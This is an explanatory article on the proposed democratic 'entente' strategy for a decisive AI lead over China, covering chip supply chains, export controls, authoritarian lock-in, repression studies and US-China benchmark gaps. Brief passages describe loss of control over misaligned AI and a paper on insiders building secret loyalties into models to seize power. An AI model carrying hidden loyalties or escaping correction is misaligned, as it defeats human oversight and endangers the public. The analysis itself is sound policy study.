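# The entente strategy: a democratic coalition racing for a decisive lead in AI

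## The proposal and the argument behind it

The entente strategy is a proposal that the United States and other democracies should form a coalition, gain a clear lead over China and other authoritarian states in advanced artificial intelligence, and use that lead to set the terms on which the technology spreads. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, publicly gave it that name in October 2024 in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Most of the essay is about medicine, mental health, poverty and work. The strategy takes up two paragraphs of a chapter on peace and governance, and Amodei presents it as a "current guess". Supporters have since read those paragraphs as a plan of action, while critics have read them as a manifesto for a race they consider reckless.

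The essay is about what Amodei calls powerful AI, by which he means a model that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can use a computer as a remote employee does, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026, and he asks what the five to ten years after its arrival could bring. He expects the technology to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but he does not expect the same in politics, because AI can help both sides of a conflict. If anything, he thinks it favours autocrats, since it should make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He also recalls the failed hopes that trade would liberalise China and that the internet would favour democracy. He concludes that democracies need to have the upper hand when powerful AI appears.

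### From the supply chain to "eternal 1991"

The coalition begins by securing its supply chain, which for AI mostly means chips. A developer trains a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time) on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, then needs more chips to serve it to users. People in the field call this computing power compute, and very few firms can supply it. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Japanese firms supply much of the remaining equipment and many of the chemicals. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* urges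 Washington to work closely with Tokyo to keep China from dominating AI.

This concentration has ordinary industrial causes. A leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, a single lithography machine costs well over a hundred million, and the know-how builds up over decades of production with the same suppliers. A newcomer has to match all of this while the incumbents move on to the next generation. The concentration happens to help the entente strategy, because nearly every bottleneck lies in a democracy friendly to the United States, but it is also a weakness, because so much of the manufacturing is in Taiwan, which Beijing claims.

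Next the coalition has to scale quickly, which means training larger models with more compute and more data. For years, this has improved models' abilities fairly reliably. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply published the same month, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark describes this step more bluntly as racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people do.

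While it speeds itself up, the coalition slows its adversaries by "blocking or delaying" their access to chips and the machines that make them. It does this through export controls, which are legal limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, considers the controls on ASML's sales to China necessary, but adds that they reduce the revenue that funds research from which American AI hardware also benefits.

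Once the coalition has better AI, it pursues military superiority, which serves as the stick. The essay does not specify which weapons or capabilities would provide this superiority, or how the coalition would show that it had them.

The coalition offers a growing number of countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become more isolated, until they too are better off accepting the offer. They give up competing with the democracies, and in return they receive the benefits and avoid a fight with a stronger opponent. The passage names no coalition members or adversaries, though the chapter's remarks about a second Cold War leave little doubt that China is one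 of the adversaries.

If all of this works, Amodei writes, the result could "optimistically" be an "eternal 1991". The phrase refers to Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist who argued in 1989 that liberal democracy had no serious competitor left. The New Republic's *Francis Fukuyama Was Right About Liberal Democracy* recounts that his article came out before the Berlin Wall fell, and that the Soviet flag came down over the Kremlin in December 1991. Amodei wants that moment to last. He knows the original did not, and he opens the same chapter by remarking that the final triumph Fukuyama wrote about has not happened yet.

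Once democracies control the best AI, Amodei hopes they can open channels of information that autocracies lack the skill to block, and give every dissident an AI adviser as good as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He thinks free information and better living conditions would then gradually tilt the world's governments towards democracy. Discussions of the strategy often skip this later stage, but Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, makes it the main point. In that version, China may have the civilian benefits of AI only if it stops its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI then breaks Chinese censorship, and better-informed Chinese citizens win democratic reforms for themselves.

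Corr restates Amodei's proposal with more confidence. Amodei writes that democracies may be able to turn a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", into a durable one. Corr writes of a permanent advantage, and Corr's version of the strategy requires a monopoly on the most powerful AI. Corr also wants the G7 and NATO to set up a joint task force within months.

### The name and the missing RAND paper

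An entente is an understanding between states, usually looser than an alliance. The best-known one joined Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. Amodei does not explain why he chose the word, but he attributes it in a footnote to a forthcoming paper of that title from RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to US defence planning. He writes that the paper "lays out roughly the strategy" in his essay. Tegmark also writes that RAND calls the strategy the entente, but he cites no RAND text, so he may be relying on Amodei's footnote. He adds that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

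RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title in the two years since. Public debate has therefore relied on Amodei's summary, and readers judging the proposal cannot consult the fuller version for any conditions or caveats.

The closest published parallel is a July 2025 RAND report that describes eight futures after AGI. One of them, "The New '90s", closely echoes "eternal 1991". According to the summary carried by geopolitic.ro (2025), centralised development of AGI in this future strengthens the United States while everyone else trails behind. In another, "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. Describing these scenarios does not amount to recommending any of them.

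RAND has published other approaches to AI strategy, so the entente strategy should not be treated as RAND's position. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describe six archetypal strategies that the United States could learn from. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, reject the idea of a race to be won and argue that Washington should focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however the technology develops.

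### Where the ideas came from

The oldest idea in the strategy is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, meaning a technological lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes any strategy built on such an advantage, lists Amodei among the influential people who take the idea seriously. That is fair, but he asks for less in his essay than Bostrom's definition would allow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes his proposal more closely. In its account, the democracies stay ahead and then use their position to press other states into a non-proliferation regime, mainly through diplomacy rather than force, perhaps promoting democratic reform along the way.

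Washington had meanwhile arrived at the industrial half of the plan. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. It also urged joint controls on chipmaking equipment with the Netherlands and Japan, and a technology coalition of democracies. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States should no longer settle for a relative advantage and should keep as large a lead as it could. The next month the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. These restrictions had been in place for two years when Amodei proposed blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips.

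The most direct precedent is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Its chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" argues that AI far beyond human ability would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, that China could still compete, and that a healthy lead would give democracies time to get safety right. Amodei's passage has much the same structure, but its tone is milder and it omits the government-run project that Aschenbrenner expected to carry out the strategy.

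Corr believes Amodei introduced a new incentive. As far as he knew, nobody before October 2024 had published the idea of offering AI's benefits in exchange for peace and then using the same technology to defeat censorship. The plan to defeat censorship may have been new. It is doubtful that the offer of benefits was, since Aschenbrenner had already suggested sharing peaceful benefits with a broad group of countries, including non-democracies, if they gave up their own programmes.

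A similar proposal soon came from the foreign-policy establishment. In December 2024, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, by Zelikow, Cuéllar, Schmidt and Jason Matheny, called on the United States to start working very hard with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Schmidt and Matheny had both served on the 2021 commission, and Matheny was by then the head of RAND. Nothing identifies the paper as the forthcoming one in Amodei's footnote, but it shows that these ideas were circulating among a small group of people.

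### What the strategy is not

American dominance without allies would keep both the lead and its benefits in one country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a US-led partnership with allies and warns that, if the US held the lead alone, adversaries could fear a surprise first move decided in secret by a single national leader. Under deterrence by parity, each side could hurt the other so badly that neither could dictate terms, whereas the entente strategy aims to put the coalition in a position to do so. In a mutual slowdown, the rivals would agree to limit AI development before either had won, which is close to the "detente" that Tegmark recommends.

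### Seven premises

Amodei describes the plan in two paragraphs but leaves much of the argument unstated. The full argument depends on seven claims, and its supporters are more confident in some than in others.

1. AI could make authoritarian rule permanent. Dictatorships have usually depended on large numbers of people to watch, censor and enforce, and those people can tire, defect or refuse. A regime that hands this work to machines loses that weak point, and might then last indefinitely, a condition often called authoritarian lock-in. Supporters treat the danger as close to settled. Amodei calls AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate", and that judgement drives everything else in the passage. Yet the passage argues only that AI gives autocrats better tools. It never gets as far as permanence.

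2. A lead in AI can be decisive. Being ahead is not enough, because the rival must be unable to resist the leader's main demands, and for long enough that waiting does not help. Supporters are fairly sure that millions of expert-level AI workers would translate into military strength. How long the advantage would last is another matter, and here Amodei's wording turns careful: the lead may be temporary, and its conversion into something durable is a possibility he raises.

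3. The coalition can keep its rivals behind. The concentration of chipmaking makes this the most concrete of the seven claims, and the one on which governments had acted before the essay appeared. Supporters regard it as practicable, though not as airtight. "Delaying" is a modest word, and a delay helps only if the coalition does something decisive before it runs out.

4. Shared benefits win over other countries. This is a hope. It assumes that the benefits are large and that the coalition can withhold them from countries that refuse. It also assumes that governments will accept medicine and growth in return for backing someone else's programme to promote democracy. Amodei himself writes that success would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance between carrot and stick.

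5. A democratic coalition can form and hold. Amodei lists close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments among the requirements, and expects it to be very difficult. Governments also have to trust one another. European scepticism about depending on American AI, in Giambertoni's judgement, is a legitimate response to a relationship that has grown lopsided. And holding together is of little use if the members stop being democracies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* raises this problem for any group that controls AI far beyond human ability, since such a group would be strong enough to escape political checks at home.

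6. The lead leaves time to make AI safe. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking, and researchers do not yet know how to do this reliably for systems more capable than themselves. If it fails, people may lose control, in the sense that they can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built. A comfortable lead would in principle let the front-runner slow down and work on the problem. Aschenbrenner makes this argument openly. Amodei's entente passage does not contain it, which is the strangest gap in the text, because he had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 per cent only a year earlier. The likely reason is the essay's purpose. It describes a world in which things go right, and it leaves misaligned AI to discussions of risk. For the strategy as a whole this premise is indispensable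 all the same, and it is the one Tegmark attacks.

7. The rival accepts terms instead of escalating. Amodei presents acceptance as what an isolated adversary would eventually find to be in its own interest. But the sequel to the plan, with its uncensored information and its help for dissidents, is meant to weaken exactly the kind of government that would have to sign. A leadership that had read the essay might see in the bargain a slower form of defeat, and might prefer to take risks while it still could. Supporters say little about this, and it is better described as a hope than as a finding.

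Some of these claims can fail without ruining the plan. If the benefits win over few countries, the coalition still has its military lead, and the strategy narrows to something like ordinary containment. But if there is no time for safety work, success at every other step only makes the disaster happen sooner.

Two of the claims are also in tension. The more decisive a lead is, the more reason the rival has to race for it instead of accepting terms later. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a simple model of this in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and both countries' choices determine which is likely to do so. That country receives a payoff *A*, and the other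 receives a payoff *B* from adopting the technology later. Acceleration also makes the resulting AGI more dangerous.

When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of haste, both countries tend to accelerate, and they can get stuck doing so even though both would do better by changing course together. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries are alike and share the same information and beliefs about gains and dangers. The entente strategy is meant to make the countries unequal, so that the first assumption no longer holds. A rival without chips may have little chance of coming first however hard it tries, which would reduce what it gains from racing. But if it still thinks it can win, it has every reason to believe what the coalition says about how much the winner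 would gain.

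## Permanent authoritarian rule as the reason to lead

Supporters of the entente strategy want a democratic lead mainly because they fear authoritarian lock-in, in which AI makes a dictatorship permanent. The term refers only to how long a regime could last, not to how cruel it is or how much territory it holds.

Ordinary dictatorships can last a long time, as the Kim family's rule of North Korea since 1948 shows. But they can still fall, as others have, when the ruler dies and the heirs quarrel, the army changes sides, the state loses a war, or the ruling party's members stop believing in it. Under lock-in, none of these events would bring down the regime.

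Surveillance technology can spread without producing lock-in. A government that buys facial-recognition cameras makes protest riskier, but it can still lose an election or fall to a coup. Lock-in also differs from conquest. Nazi Germany overran most of Europe but lost it within a few years, and a regime could make itself permanent at home without attacking a neighbour. Lock-in can be national, where the people of one state can't free themselves, or global, where one regime or a handful of them rule everyone. Much of the case for racing depends on whether national lock-in would become global.

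### Replacing the enforcers

A dictator needs other people to do most of the watching, arresting and shooting. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people in 1989 and had well over 150,000 informers, in a country of some 16 million. Anyone doing such work may one day refuse. Popović's movement had spent months winning over the police before crowds stormed the parliament in Belgrade in October 2000. The police largely gave up fighting the crowds, and Milošević fell.

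Amodei bases his argument on this dependence in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI. He writes that humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, and that an autocracy that relied on AI would not face those limits.

He describes four tools that worry him most. Millions or billions of armed drones, coordinated by powerful AI, could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. AI surveillance could break into computer systems, read the world's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. AI propaganda could come from a personal agent that uses what it has learned about its user over years to shape their opinions. A "virtual Bismarck" could advise a ruler on strategy, including how best to use the other three tools.

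Together, these tools would take over much of the work of soldiers, informers, propagandists and senior advisers. When Amodei discussed soldiers again in March 2026, he pointed out that human troops can question or refuse unlawful orders and warned that drone armies under one person's command could remove that check, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million-drone army* (2026).

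Machines are safer enforcers than policemen only if they reliably obey, a condition Amodei doesn't dwell on. A government that deployed drones it couldn't control would be less secure than one that relied on policemen, so the regime must have solved alignment, at least well enough for its own purposes. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes successful alignment to bad values among the routes to AI-enabled totalitarianism. Lock-in and loss of control are therefore partly alternatives, because the easier it is to keep AI obedient, the more reason there is to fear lock-in and the less reason to fear loss of control.

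Rulers also need people who work and pay taxes. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, an often critical commentary on Amodei's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that ordinary people may stop mattering to the economy, to military power and to the running of the state. He thinks this would remove the foundations of democracy everywhere, including in the countries that are supposed to lead, and doesn't think it especially favours autocracies.

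### Why such a regime might not decay

A regime without human enforcers might withstand opposition from its subjects, but it would still have to survive the deaths of its rulers. The economist Bryan Caplan examined that problem well before the current wave of AI in *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), which treated lasting totalitarian rule as a global catastrophic risk. It appeared in a volume that also covered nuclear war and pandemics.

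Caplan had already summarised his argument on the blog Econlib (2005). He argued that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders is as committed as the last. But while free countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and contact with the outside world demoralises those leaders. He therefore warned against any technology that helps to solve the succession problem, and against any movement towards world government, which would remove the outside rivals. In a later Econlib post (2008), he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more, though he admits that this involves guesswork.

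AI may be the technology Caplan had in mind. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by AGI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. Human leaders die and change their minds, but an AI system is digital information, so its operators can keep exact copies in many places, compare them to catch any drift, and restore the original after damage. Copies of the system could then keep applying a dictator's wishes to new circumstances after the dictator's death. The argument is about what would be feasible, and it is strongest when the institution already has overwhelming power, because then nobody outside can overthrow it.

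The argument is weaker for one state among several, where Caplan's dilemma might still apply. Amodei thinks a balance of power would not be enough, because even if several powers had equally strong AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own people, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Those people would have no powerful AI of their own. Who is right probably depends on how much of the regime's research and planning AI can do. If AI can do nearly all of it, the regime can keep up without exposing a rising generation to foreign ideas.

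*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, places permanent authoritarian rule somewhat below the most pressing problems because the path to it involves several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself.

### What the studies of AI and repression found

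Economists have measured whether today's AI tools help a regime control unrest, though nobody can observe whether its rule will be permanent. The most careful evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined 9,267 episodes of unrest reported by news media between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. They identified purchases from facial-recognition companies by the police and other public-security agencies, then compared prefectures, the administrative level below China's provinces, quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Its purchases of high-resolution cameras also rose.

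It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later protest, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. They predicted unrest from local conditions such as thunder, rain and visibility, combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day. Weather that favoured unrest produced less of it where the police already had more AI. One standard deviation more facial-recognition AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and the same increase in AI and cameras together cut it by about half.

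AI purchases by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects modern or well-run local government. But the estimate for police AI on its own is rather imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs rather than patrol jobs. The technology was replacing some of the enforcers on whom the regime depends, but officers still had to analyse its output, and desk officers can also refuse orders.

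Repression also helped the companies. Those that won their first public-security contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest produced about ten more software products within two years, an increase of nearly half, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Some of the new software was for ordinary commercial customers. The researchers conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other, but they say explicitly that they are not claiming China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

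In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same team (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) collected data on 1,636 surveillance AI export deals from 2008 to 2021. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China in years of domestic unrest, when their political institutions were eroding in other ways too.

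The trade data don't show that importing surveillance AI turns countries into dictatorships. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies bought surveillance AI in an average of 18 deals each, compared with 8.5 for the others, and Beraja and colleagues found no erosion of electoral institutions in mature democracies that bought it from China. In an article for interest.co.nz, the researchers attribute both the imports and the institutional decline to a regime's pursuit of control. They do report suggestive evidence that autocracies and weak democracies that imported heavily from China during unrest were less likely to become mature democracies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, states that Chinese exports have enabled foreign autocrats to stifle dissent more effectively, which is a stronger claim than the trade data can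 support.

All of this is thin evidence about permanence. The studies cover little more than a decade and a technology much weaker than powerful AI. The Chinese study also measures protest, which seldom removes a dictator. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings only about one in ten. Findings about facial recognition in the street are therefore little help in judging whether AI could protect a ruler from his own generals. The modest effects found so far also don't guarantee that powerful AI would have modest effects, because no government in these studies had replaced its enforcers altogether.

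### From "lock-in is possible" to "democracies must lead"

Even if lock-in is possible, it takes a further argument to show that democracies must lead. Amodei's argument is about speed. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader may get so far ahead that others can hardly catch up. Amodei wants to make sure no authoritarian country reaches that stage first. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most serious threat because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.

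A Chinese lead need not mean global lock-in, however. Beijing would have to turn its lead into power over other countries, choose to rule them, overcome their nuclear weapons and then keep control. Amodei replies that nuclear weapons might not prevent this, because powerful AI might be able to locate submarines, manipulate the people who run nuclear forces or attack the satellites that detect launches. He adds that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment for a nuclear response. He isn't certain of any of this, but thinks the stakes are too high to take the risk. That is a fair answer to anyone who is sure that deterrence will hold, but it shows only that the danger is possible. If leading has dangers of its own, one also needs to know how likely the danger of lock-in is.

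On other defences, he accepts that drones might counter drones and that cyberdefence might improve along with cyberattack, but only if the defender has comparably powerful AI. This means democracies have to keep up to maintain a balance of power. They have to be ahead only if small leads tend to grow into large ones, so much of the argument for leading depends on that claim about how AI develops.

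A Western lead would not by itself end repression inside China either. Chinese police bought the facial-recognition systems studied in *AI-tocracy* before the American chip restrictions of October 2022, and a state can monitor its citizens with models well behind the frontier. Amodei himself thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. If equally strong rivals could each repress their own people indefinitely, a somewhat weaker China presumably could too.

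Supporters can answer that reading the messages of 1.4 billion people closely would take many chips, so export controls might make repression cruder even where they can't prevent it. Amodei adds that a coalition that dominated powerful AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, while democratic intelligence services worked to weaken them from the inside. He also hopes for an international taboo that would treat some large-scale surveillance and propaganda with powerful AI as crimes against humanity. But all of these depend on what the coalition does with its lead, and a nuclear-armed government would fiercely resist the more intrusive ones. Anthropic also concedes that better models won't be enough on their own, because China could still gain an advantage by building near-frontier AI into its economy and security services faster than democracies do.

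### Lock-in by a democracy or a company

The country or company that wins the race might impose permanent rule. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most serious threat, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of non-democratic countries with large data centres. He ranks AI companies fourth, which he admits is awkward to say as the head of one. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop their armies and intelligence agencies from turning on the public, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might bypass those safeguards. He suggests that the US government could probably record every conversation held in a public place without violating the constitution. AI could then infer most citizens' attitudes and loyalties from the recordings.

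In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could seize power in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models, which would carry it into the government and the armed forces. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover. *Here Are The Pathways* recommends audits for secret loyalties and better security during training, but notes that there is little empirical work on the problem.

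These dangers are especially serious for the entente strategy because a decisive lead concentrates the most capable AI in one country or coalition and weakens the outside powers that might resist a usurper. Caplan warned on Econlib that turning to world government to deal with catastrophic risks could pave the way for totalitarianism. A coalition of democracies that could dictate terms to everyone else would be some way towards becoming a world government.

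Some critics think the danger at home deserves more attention than the danger abroad. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out that Anthropic has a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and supplies its model Claude to classified networks through Palantir, whose software immigration officers use to track down migrants. The Decoder doesn't think this fundamentally contradicts Amodei's principles, but suggests that Anthropic's products could help strengthen autocracy at home.

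Amodei replies that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely, and would support new legislation or even a constitutional amendment to enforce the ban. He would allow autonomous weapons and strategic AI under close oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive, so that a handful of people could not operate a drone army on their own. He also wants close scrutiny of AI companies, and suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda.

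Supporters can add that democracies at least start with courts, elections and a free press. This is a good reason to want democracies rather than China to lead in AI, but a weaker reason to want anyone to have a decisive lead.

### A break-even calculation

Amodei acknowledges a "genuine tension" between building AI carefully and staying ahead of authoritarian countries. A little arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that racing cuts the chance of global lock-in by *x* percentage points and raises the chance of loss of control by *y* points. Let *L* stand for how bad lock-in would be, and *C* for how bad loss of control would be, on the same scale. Racing then prevents an expected harm of *xL* and causes an expected harm of *yC*. If *x* and *y* are both positive, racing is a mistake when

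*yC* > *xL*, or equivalently *C*/*L* > *x*/*y*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Racing lowers China's chance of gaining a decisive lead by 20 percentage points, and one in four such leads would end in global lock-in, so racing lowers the chance of Chinese lock-in by 5 points. It also raises the chance of lock-in by a democracy or a company by 1 point, so the net reduction, *x*, is 4 points. If racing raises the chance of loss of control by 2 points, the break-even ratio is 4/2, or 2, which means racing is a mistake if loss of control would be more than twice as bad as lock-in. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

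| Invented assumptions | *x* | *y* | Racing is a mistake if loss of control is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 − 1 = 4 | 2 | more than 2 times as bad |
| Only one Chinese lead in ten ends in global lock-in | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 | more than half as bad |
| Haste is much more dangerous | 5 − 1 = 4 | 8 | more than half as bad |
| Racing adds 5 points of lock-in by a democracy or company | 5 − 5 = 0 | 2 | bad at all |
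| The leader uses its lead to improve safety | 5 − 1 = 4 | −1 | (never a mistake on these terms) |

Racing can't reduce the risk of lock-in by more than the entire risk, so someone who treated Caplan's 5 per cent as the entire risk would have to keep *x* at or below 5. Racing would then be a mistake if it raised the risk of loss of control by more than 5 percentage points, unless lock-in was the worse outcome. This is a loose use of Caplan's estimate, which covers many centuries and every possible cause.

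Both quantities also depend on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, racing adds little risk of loss of control, so *y* is small, but a dictator can rely on AI to obey, so *x* may be large. If it is hard, *y* is large and *x* is small, because a regime that can't control its AI can't use it to stay in power forever. A modest change in the estimated difficulty of alignment can therefore change the ratio a lot.

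### Why people who accept the same facts disagree

Two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about *C*/*L*. Loss of control might kill everyone, whereas lock-in would leave survivors and perhaps some hope of recovery. For anyone who cares greatly about future generations, that could make loss of control many times worse. But permanent totalitarian rule could mean enormous, endless suffering, which some people consider worse than extinction. Loss of control also has milder forms, in which people survive but no longer run the world. In his 2024 essay, Amodei treats AI-powered authoritarianism as extremely bad but doesn't say whether it would be worse than loss of control.

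Amodei and Tegmark may also have different alternatives in mind. Amodei thinks stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on, so for him the alternative to a democratic lead is an authoritarian one. Tegmark thinks both sides could hold back, so he compares the race with a world in which both dangers are smaller. Neither view depends on how Chinese police use facial recognition.

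People also disagree about whether *y* is positive at all. Amodei proposes to slow autocracies by a few years by denying them chips, and to use the resulting buffer to build AI more carefully. Whether developers would use it that way depends on how companies and governments behave under competition. Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects the foundations of democracy to give way by default, agrees entirely with Amodei that the United States should not sell China chips or chipmaking tools. But export controls can reduce China's chances without requiring any American company to hurry, so a person can take lock-in seriously, support the controls and still oppose the race.

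## What makes an AI lead decisive

Supporters of the entente strategy want democracies to be ahead in AI because they expect a small lead to grow into a decisive one. But "lead" can mean at least four different things, which are easily confused. A country has a model lead if its best AI can do things that a rival's best AI won't be able to do for months. It has a compute lead if it has more of the chips that train and run AI. It has an adoption lead if its companies, government and armed forces use AI more, whoever built the models. And it has coercive power if it can make a rival give up something the rival badly wants to keep.

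The coalition would need coercive power to set terms, and that is hard to get. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterring an opponent from compelling one. Compelling is usually harder because the opponent has to give way publicly, whereas a deterred opponent only has to stay put.

The four kinds of lead don't have to belong to the same country. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) imagines an American model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China runs AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other and survives the other side's countermeasures and the next model release.

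### How far ahead the United States is

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, Dan Wang, who writes about China's political economy, put the American lead at six to nine months in models and about seven to one in compute. He gives no method for either figure. Others have measured the model lead by testing models, which takes some statistics because no single test covers everything a model can do.

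CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the model solves the task with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)).

CAISI estimates the abilities of models and the difficulty of tasks together, using the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). It can then find when an American model first matched the ability of a new Chinese one. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

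DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months, and the choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, both scored 96 per cent on one public mathematics contest. On a private CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. Developers can train towards public tests, and leading models already score close to the maximum on the older ones. On CAISI's overall scale GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, which means its odds of solving a task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. On a task where DeepSeek's model had a 50 per cent chance of success, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance.

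Gaps expressed as percentages are hard to interpret, because a few points can represent a few weeks of progress on an easy test and most of a year on a hard one. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent in October.

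The table compares seven estimates in months. Five concern open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The strongest of those in 2026 have been Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index, much as CAISI does. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), focuses on hacking. The other estimates come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the pseudonymous analyst scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), and from Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

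| Estimate by | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
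| scaling01 | Kimi K3, overall ability | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations | China's general position after Kimi K3 | 6 to 8 months |

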